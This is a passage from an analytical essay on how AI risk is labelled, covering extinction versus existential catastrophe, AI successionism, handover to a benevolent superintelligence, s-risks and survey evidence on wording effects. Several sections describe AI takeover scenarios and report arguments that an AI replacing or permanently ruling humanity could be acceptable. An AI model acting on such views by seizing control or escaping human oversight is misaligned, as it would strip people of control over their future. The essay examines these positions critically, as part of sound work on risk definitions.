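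Greaves argues that human extinction is so bad, from an impartial point of view, because people have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to support huge populations and perhaps settle other planets. If the AI that replaces us has both, the takeover "need not be a catastrophe". In a footnote she relaxes the first requirement, because an AI that felt nothing could still create many other beings who lived well. Her best definition in terms of extinction is the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which adds sentience to Bostrom's phrase. By this definition, a universe of intelligent machines that felt nothing would be a catastrophe, but B would not.

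Sienicki and Sienicki assume the opposite, that the extinction of the human species would also end humanity's prospects, so they class it as existential. They write that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects has to define continuity and revise the classification. That demand is fair but hard to meet, because it isn't obvious whether it would be enough for the AI to remember us, to have learned from our books, or to care about the same things.

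Some people would welcome AI replacing humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes these "AI successionists" in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take over from us. Samuel attended, as did staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

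Faggella argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity just happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he thinks it would be parochial to stand in the way out of loyalty to our own species. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, made a similar argument in 2015 and accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for siding with people. Musk seems to have softened since. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one.

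Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reason for people to defend themselves, but it doesn't show that the civilisation in B is worthless, since its members would presumably be valuable to themselves. A simpler objection is that the AI in B kills eight billion people who never agreed to it. Someone could believe the result has enormous value and still consider this way of reaching it a monstrous crime. Many successionists might agree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes those who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, such as Faggella, from more extreme believers, such as the founders of a church for the worship of an AI "Godhead". The more moderate group is not quite asking for B.

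*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that people assume the future under an unaligned AI would be nearly worthless because they picture a paperclip maximizer. The post relies partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence, but the paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment, and a real AI might have more interesting goals.

Paul Christiano took seriously the possibility that an unaligned AI could be a good successor to humanity, and proposed a thought experiment with simulated civilisations to work out which kinds of mind would qualify. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* recounts that he still concluded aligned AI would be preferable. One reason to agree with him is that people who have an aligned AI can spend a century deciding whether they want successors, while nobody can reverse a replacement that has already happened.

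Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that attention to machine successors hides another kind of successor. Many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres expects ordinary humans to die out in that world too, because they would be useless to the posthumans and would take up resources. Bostrom's definition counts the same future as a success, so Torres is objecting to what the label leaves out. The prediction is a guess, since people have driven many less capable species to extinction but have also set aside land for some.

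The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks successionists are few but hold very influential positions. The *Wall Street Journal* essay that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* draws on calls theirs "a niche position". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a reason to expect more of them, which is that the dangers of AI are painful to think about and it is a relief to believe that our replacement would be heroic or inevitable. This may explain why someone holds the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

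With B at 1%, the dispute changes the existential total by one point. But a reader who thinks that an AI capable of wiping us out would probably flourish might give B 4% and A 1%. This reader's existential total is 7% (1 + 3 + 3) if flourishing successors don't count as a catastrophe, and still 11% if they do. Human extinction stays at 5% in every case, which is an advantage of the plainer word "extinction".

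### Obedient AI in bad hands

The AI in D and E does exactly what its users want. D is close to the shriek in which a small group controls the first superintelligence. Bostrom added that whether this outcome counts as a shriek depends on the group's values, so a generous oligarchy might not qualify. But it can count even without misery, if the rulers settle for "a very small part of all the good things" that a posthuman world could contain.

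Greaves uses a grimmer example, a permanent regime under which most people's lives go very badly. She expects even people who see nothing terrible in human extinction to count such a regime as an existential catastrophe. A comfortable dictatorship would clearly count as one for Bostrom, but less clearly for her.

The 3% for D also covers only regimes that last, and nobody could know just after the takeover whether a regime would. If an existential catastrophe is a collapse in expected value, as Greaves prefers, then a regime that looked permanent but fell after a century would count too, and the total would be higher than 10%.

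E kills more than 1.6 billion people but does not count toward the existential total. Bostrom wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, the Black Death and both world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". A worse virus would move E into the same column as A. Bostrom's list of bangs includes a doomsday virus that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might engineer. He also mentioned Australian researchers who accidentally produced a mousepox virus with 100% mortality while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice.

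Whether D and E involve unfriendly AI depends on the definition. In his 2001 glossary, Yudkowsky ruled out obeying orders that hurt other people, so by that standard the AI in D is acting in an unFriendly way. Under his later definition, which depends on the AI's aims, an obedient AI is probably neither Friendly nor unFriendly. It has no harmful aims of its own, and other people might have used it to cure diseases.

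The glossary also defines an AI as unFriendly if its makers didn't follow Friendly AI design principles. Hardly anyone builds AI to the design Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, so nearly every AI in the table would count as unFriendly, including the harmless ones in the last row. It makes more sense to classify an AI by what it does.

E is more complicated because the person who wants the virus might falsely claim to be working on a vaccine. If an otherwise Friendly AI believed this and helped, Yudkowsky would have called this a failure of Friendliness, meaning a mistake that doesn't make the AI itself unFriendly. On that reading, the label counts D but not E, and the total is 16%.

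### An AI that people stop in time

F is the most likely of the six outcomes, but it counts toward only one of the four totals. It could kill hundreds of millions of people, far above the threshold of 50 deaths in a law like California's. It is neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe, because most of humanity survives and can recover, and its death toll falls just short of the threshold of a tenth of humanity.

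F is clearly unfriendly AI by Yudkowsky's definitions, since the machine's goals are harmful whatever the outcome. The LessWrong Wiki used both "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" only for superintelligence, so F might not count under its definition, because an AI that people managed to stop probably wasn't superintelligent. Without F, the unfriendly total drops from 13% to 8%.

Halfway through F, with the AI still at large and nobody sure of stopping it, the situation would be an existential risk in the same sense as the first atomic test. F ends without an existential catastrophe, so anyone who counts only catastrophes would leave it out, although such a near miss would be strong evidence about how likely A is.

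### A benevolent takeover

The table has no row for an AI that takes over the world and runs it well. Yudkowsky hoped for something close to this in 2001. In his Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence runs the solar system as an operating system runs a computer, and keeps the peace among its inhabitants. Everyone can stay on Earth or upload, with a six-billionth share of the solar system. People can do anything they like with their share, but trying to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house produces an "illegal operation" error.

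Yudkowsky explained the need for a single system by comparing the alternative to turning over a pack of cards. If each advanced AI founded its own territory and ran it by its own idea of Friendliness, most might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and overpower everyone who lacked a perfect defence. If defences were perfect, nobody could rescue the victims when the rulers of one territory created trillions of minds and tortured them. He thought these dangers made a Sysop likely, but he left the decision to the AI, since it depended on facts that its programmers might not know.

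A Sysop that worked as Yudkowsky hoped would be Friendly, and nobody would have to die. Bostrom listed a friendly superintelligence among the possible ways to prevent an existential catastrophe. But people would have permanently given up control of their future, and Sienicki and Sienicki consider "meaningful human agency", along with survival and a working civilisation, when they classify an outcome.

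By late 2026 people were arguing about this under the name "handover". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the direction of the species. A researcher at one of the big AI companies told Teslo that he didn't prefer permanent disempowerment but could see no other option after superintelligence, and that it was still much better than everyone dying. She objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct, and asks what democracy would mean there and when most of humanity is supposed to have consented to it.

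Scott Alexander is more welcoming. He has written that if we built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction, for itself and for humanity. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) mentions this alongside Musk's remark about the bootloader. The two ideas should be classed separately, though they may provoke the same reaction, because Alexander wants the AI to look after people, while a bootloader's job ends once the main program is running.

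Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected handover in late November 2026, but Williams was not persuaded, as the title of his post indicates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know handover is deeply unwanted and have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative he has heard either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

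This disagreement could change the totals more than any other. If 20 of the 82 percentage points in the last row were benevolent takeovers, someone who shares the hopes Yudkowsky had in 2001 would still put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 10%, but it would be 30% for anyone who counts every permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe.

### Worlds full of suffering

People who care most about preventing suffering coined "s-risk", short for "suffering risk", for the danger of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Yudkowsky's territory of torturers is one example, but an s-risk doesn't require cruelty. An indifferent superintelligence might create vast numbers of worker programs and give them something like pain, because pain is an effective way to steer behaviour.

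The term "existential catastrophe" can cover both a future full of torture and an empty one, without distinguishing between them. To apply Greaves's comparison with extinction, suppose that extinction is worth 0, the future we can expect today is worth 100 and a future full of torture is worth −200. The torture is then three times as great a loss as extinction, but it only has to pass the same threshold to count as an existential catastrophe. In 2002, Bostrom noted in a parenthesis that a selfish upload's world might be "worse than worthless", but he put it in the same class as worlds that merely fall far short of what was possible.

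Almost any row of the table could also involve vast suffering. The flourishing civilisation in B might depend on suffering workers. So might a future in the last row, where people stay in charge and live splendidly. Someone who looked only at how humanity was doing would miss that suffering.

Those who give suffering great weight may even doubt that A belongs in the existential total. Greaves notes that on such views early human extinction may not be bad. Bostrom allowed for something similar when he discussed collective suicide. In a Greek myth, Silenus tells King Midas that people would be better off never existing. Bostrom thought that if this were true, collective suicide shouldn't count as an existential disaster. Excluding A for this reason would lower the total from 10% to 6%.

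Fear of s-risks can be a reason to want a benevolent takeover, since a ruler with complete control could stop anyone from creating a place of extreme suffering. It can equally be a reason to fear a takeover, since no one could stop the ruler if they turned out to be cruel or careless.

### The same beliefs, different numbers

Two people who accept every figure in the table can still give a reporter different numbers for the risk from AI. One says 5% because they count only extinction, and the other says 18% because they count all six outcomes. People who disagree about the dangers can also give the same number. Someone who fears only a machine (10% for A and zero for every other bad outcome) and someone who fears only a dictator (10% for D and zero for the rest) will both report a 10% existential risk.

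A label can also affect which work looks worth doing. If no AI maker intends a disaster, a perfect method for giving AI the goals its makers intend would eliminate A, B, C and F and cut the existential total from 10% to 3%. It would not reduce the chance of D and might increase it, because a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably obeys.

Perfect safeguards against people who misuse AI or seize power with it would eliminate D and E and cut the existential total to 7%. The total for unfriendly AI, in the narrower sense, would stay at 13%, so someone who tracked only that figure might conclude that the safeguards had achieved nothing.

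Both kinds of concern are easy to find in current writing. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that this would be lethal. If they are right, it hardly matters who owns the machine, because the owners would die too.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin focuses much more on the owners. He criticises a "plan C" that Alexander wants to keep open, in which the more responsible AI companies race ahead, build a very powerful and dangerous AI, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is almost the same as openly trying to dominate everyone else, though it sounds much kinder. Someone worried about A would see the plan as giving the companies time to get the machine's goals right, while someone worried about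 D would see it as making a few people who are sure they are the good guys the first owners of a superintelligence.

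## Whether the wording changes estimates and attention

A broader outcome should never get a lower probability than a narrower one it includes. The invented totals in the last section follow that rule, but people's actual estimates sometimes don't.

### Three versions of one question

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. They released the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and a journal published a revised version in October 2025. Most respondents received one of three questions at random. Each question began "What probability do you put on", followed by a cause and the words "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and one also included a deadline.

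| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey, where the mean was 20.5% for the question about losing control and 15.7% for the broader one. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the higher median "weirdly more" and suggested that it might be chance, since different people had answered the two questions. That was a reasonable suggestion, with only about 150 people per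 question.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for 2023. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 percentage points, so the gap of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could easily be noise. Grace and colleagues don't report a test of either difference. They describe the answers as "mostly consistent", which is fair because the effect is real but small. It looks bigger in the medians because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

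The format of the question mattered more. Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers for the worst category should have been higher than those for extinction or disempowerment, because the category is at least as broad and the question assumed that such AI would exist. But the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. Presumably people give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to take that probability from the other four.

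Other wordings had far larger effects. The same researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing so at every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The graduates' median answer was 5% in one version and about 1 in 15 million in another, which gave examples of the odds of rare events.

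None of the three questions separates extinction from disempowerment, so the survey can't show whether researchers would give a lower estimate for extinction alone. Grace's 2022 post accidentally misled a reader by calling one result "x-risk" and the other "human extinction", although both questions had named the same outcome. The reader commented that the gap between the results hadn't seemed surprising at first, because x-risk is the broader category.

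### A tenth of humanity, or all but 5,000 people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes by 2100, and the table adds those for AI.

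| | Catastrophe, any cause | Extinction, any cause | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (AI experts in the last two columns) | 20% | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 2.13% | 0.38% |

These estimates fall, as they should, when the outcome changes from catastrophe to extinction. The AI experts' estimate drops to a quarter and the superforecasters' to less than a fifth. The choice of outcome also affects how much the two groups seem to disagree. For all causes combined, the experts' figure is about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times as high for extinction.

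Despite its name, the tournament had no question about existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. When a reader asked why, someone who had worked on the results guessed that deaths were easier to define.

The institute tried a broader definition in a smaller project in April and May 2023, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The project defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

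One commenter thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. In his scenarios the economy booms under AI control and some people survive, so neither part of the definition applies. The organisers replied that they had wanted something closer to Ord's definition but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether humanity's potential had been destroyed.

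The two groups came much closer on another question. They gave 40% and 30% for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This question changed both the outcome and the deadline, so the closer estimates do not show that the groups had only been arguing about definitions. A further question kept the deadline of 2100 and asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%, a wider gap in percentage points than before. Most of the agreement probably came from the longer period or the milder harms.

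Both projects are now useful mainly as evidence about definitions. The tournament stopped taking forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. *Assessing near-term accuracy* checked 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress.

### What "catastrophe" meant in 2026

The same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert's estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. California's law would count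 an event with slightly more than 50 deaths as catastrophic, so a journalist could honestly report either 62% or 1% as the experts' estimate of catastrophic risk.

The same month, MIT researchers published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a panel of 272 experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level. The forecasting panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.08% and 1%, but they counted only events that killed more than 800 million people. The panels and methods also differed, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think the experts disagreed far more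 than they did.

A vague term can also make agreement look stronger than it is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about "catastrophic risks". Asked for the biggest misconception about such risk, one respondent said that people rule it out as impossible, and another said that people blame "rogue AI" instead of slow harms that accumulate. Both could be among the 78% while worrying about different things.

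The insiders' shorthand "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, is also ambiguous. Some people use "doom" only for extinction while others use it more broadly, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The odds that alarmed so many readers in September 2026 were 10%, 20% or higher, Axios reported.

A difference between groups of people can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. The mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space,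 and asked the question more than two years later.

Estimates often differ by a factor of four or more depending on which outcome the question asks about, as they should. Changes to the question that should make little difference can also shift estimates, usually by a few percentage points but sometimes by much more. Nobody seems to have measured how experts' estimates change when otherwise identical questions name extinction, disempowerment or both.

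That study would be easy to design. Researchers could ask one random group of AI experts about extinction, a second about permanent disempowerment without extinction, and a third about either, all with the same deadline and format. If people answer consistently, the average estimates from the first two groups should add up to the third group's average, apart from chance. Opinions vary so much that researchers would need about 900 people per group, or 2,700 in total, to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points. Grace and colleagues had nearly that many.

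### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

The complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms is at least partly a claim about individual psychology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that part in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

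The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

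The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation mostly didn't fall, which suggests that the headlines didn't distract people from those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines | Still significant after correction? |
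|---|---|---|
| Capability, experiment 1 (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, experiment 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | No |
| Impact, experiment 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact, experiment 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood, experiment 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, experiment 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and a few of those would look significant by luck. The one result a critic could cite is the drop of 0.42, which had a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it, and its figures imply a true effect between a drop of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least straight after reading.

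In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. AI researchers also worry about both kinds of harm. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any of the other ten scenarios. MIT's experts could each pick three top concerns for the next five years, and no more than 27% of them picked any single risk.

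*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum essay, uses Hoes and Gilardi's results to argue that one worry about AI tends to add to another. The rise of 0.18 in the first experiment fits this, but the rise was smaller in the third and no longer significant after the correction. The results are better evidence that one worry doesn't reduce another than that it increases it. The third experiment was partly a replication, but by the same team. A different team should repeat it over several weeks, because people see real news repeatedly and may forget five headlines by the next day.

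### Budgets, front pages and bills

Richards and colleagues were worried about governments and academics as well as ordinary readers, but a survey experiment can't show much about the first two. A survey respondent can give every risk a 9, but a funder with one grant round, an editor with one front page or a committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. A legislator might become more worried about bias after reading about extinction and still spend the whole session on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

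*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reaches a similar conclusion. It takes the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

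Examples of neglect are not enough to show that talk of existential risk has distracted institutions. Swoboda and colleagues break one version of the argument into three steps: hype and investment in AI rose, talk of existential risk caused the rise, and the rise took attention from present harms. They doubt the second step because ChatGPT offers a simpler explanation. Its success attracted investment, and faster development then made people worry about existential risk. It would be hard to settle the question by counting news stories or grants before and after 2023, because so much else changed at the same time.

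A better experiment would recruit people who allocate resources, such as legislative staff or grant reviewers. Each would read a briefing about extinction, a briefing about biased decisions, or a neutral one, then divide 100 hours of committee time or a fixed sum of money among AI problems. Researchers could compare the results with real budgets and hearings at institutions that took up extinction at different times, although that comparison would be messier. Until somebody does this, the evidence counts against the distraction argument for individual readers but provides little support either way for institutions.

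### Liking a name and agreeing with a sentence

Several studies come close to testing the labels themselves. In one of three pilot studies, Rethink Priorities recruited about 1,200 people in the UK and asked how much they liked various causes, on a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal", according to the prediction-market page *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?* Across the pilots, people saw a term, a description or both. According to Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, people liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well. They consistently liked "longtermism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions, less. They generally preferred specific causes, including "AI safety", to broad ideas.

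That slightly supports the choice of "AI safety" as a respectable name, but these terms stand for different things, and people may like preventing disasters more than a philosophy. Liking a cause also doesn't show how likely someone thinks a disaster is, or whether they would vote for a law to prevent it.

Message tests have a similar limitation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners who want to mobilise the public, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find little in extinction stories that relates to their own lives. Their result is a reason to talk about different harms, but it can't show whether "extinction" works better than "existential risk" for the same harm.

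Pollsters also tend to change the claim along with the word. In a 2023 American survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", while 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI is one of the world's most important issues. Someone could think safety important because it would make extinction unlikely, so the gap doesn't show that "safety" is a more persuasive word than "extinction". The question format matters too. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only about 17% picked AI.

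Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public surveyed agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI" and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who did, was that other priorities mattered more, especially climate change. They seem to have objected more to the priority given to AI risk than to the word "extinction", but nobody showed a comparable group the same sentence with "existential risk" instead.

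Grace and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a label's breadth in their survey. They asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research" and gave examples, including research on long-term existential risks. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The addition made no detectable difference (p = 0.56), and 70% of respondents overall wanted the research to have higher priority. This is mildly encouraging for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want "AI safety" to cover all harm from AI. But adding one item to a list is a weak test, and AI researchers already have their own idea of what the phrase means.

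None of these studies tests "friendly AI" or "unfriendly AI", and there seems to be no published experiment that does. The idea that "unfriendly" makes people think of malice rests on anecdotes, such as the comments on Slashdot. We also don't know whether "existential risk" makes people more or less worried than "extinction risk" when both refer to the same event.

*Appendix C* of an opinion survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, shows how to test whether wording affects people's answers. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", asked which of ten applications used it, and tested whether the term changed the answers. A similar survey could compare "existential risk from AI", "extinction risk from AI", "catastrophic risk from AI", "unfriendly AI" and "misaligned AI". Respondents would say which outcomes their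 phrase covers, from a permanent dictatorship to the death of everyone, then estimate the probability and divide a fixed budget between this danger and others.

Half of each group should see only the label, and the other half should see the label with a description of what happens that is the same for every group. If answers differ between labels only without the description, people are reading different outcomes into the labels, and a definition would solve the problem. If answers still differ with the description, the word itself is affecting people, and a definition won't be enough.
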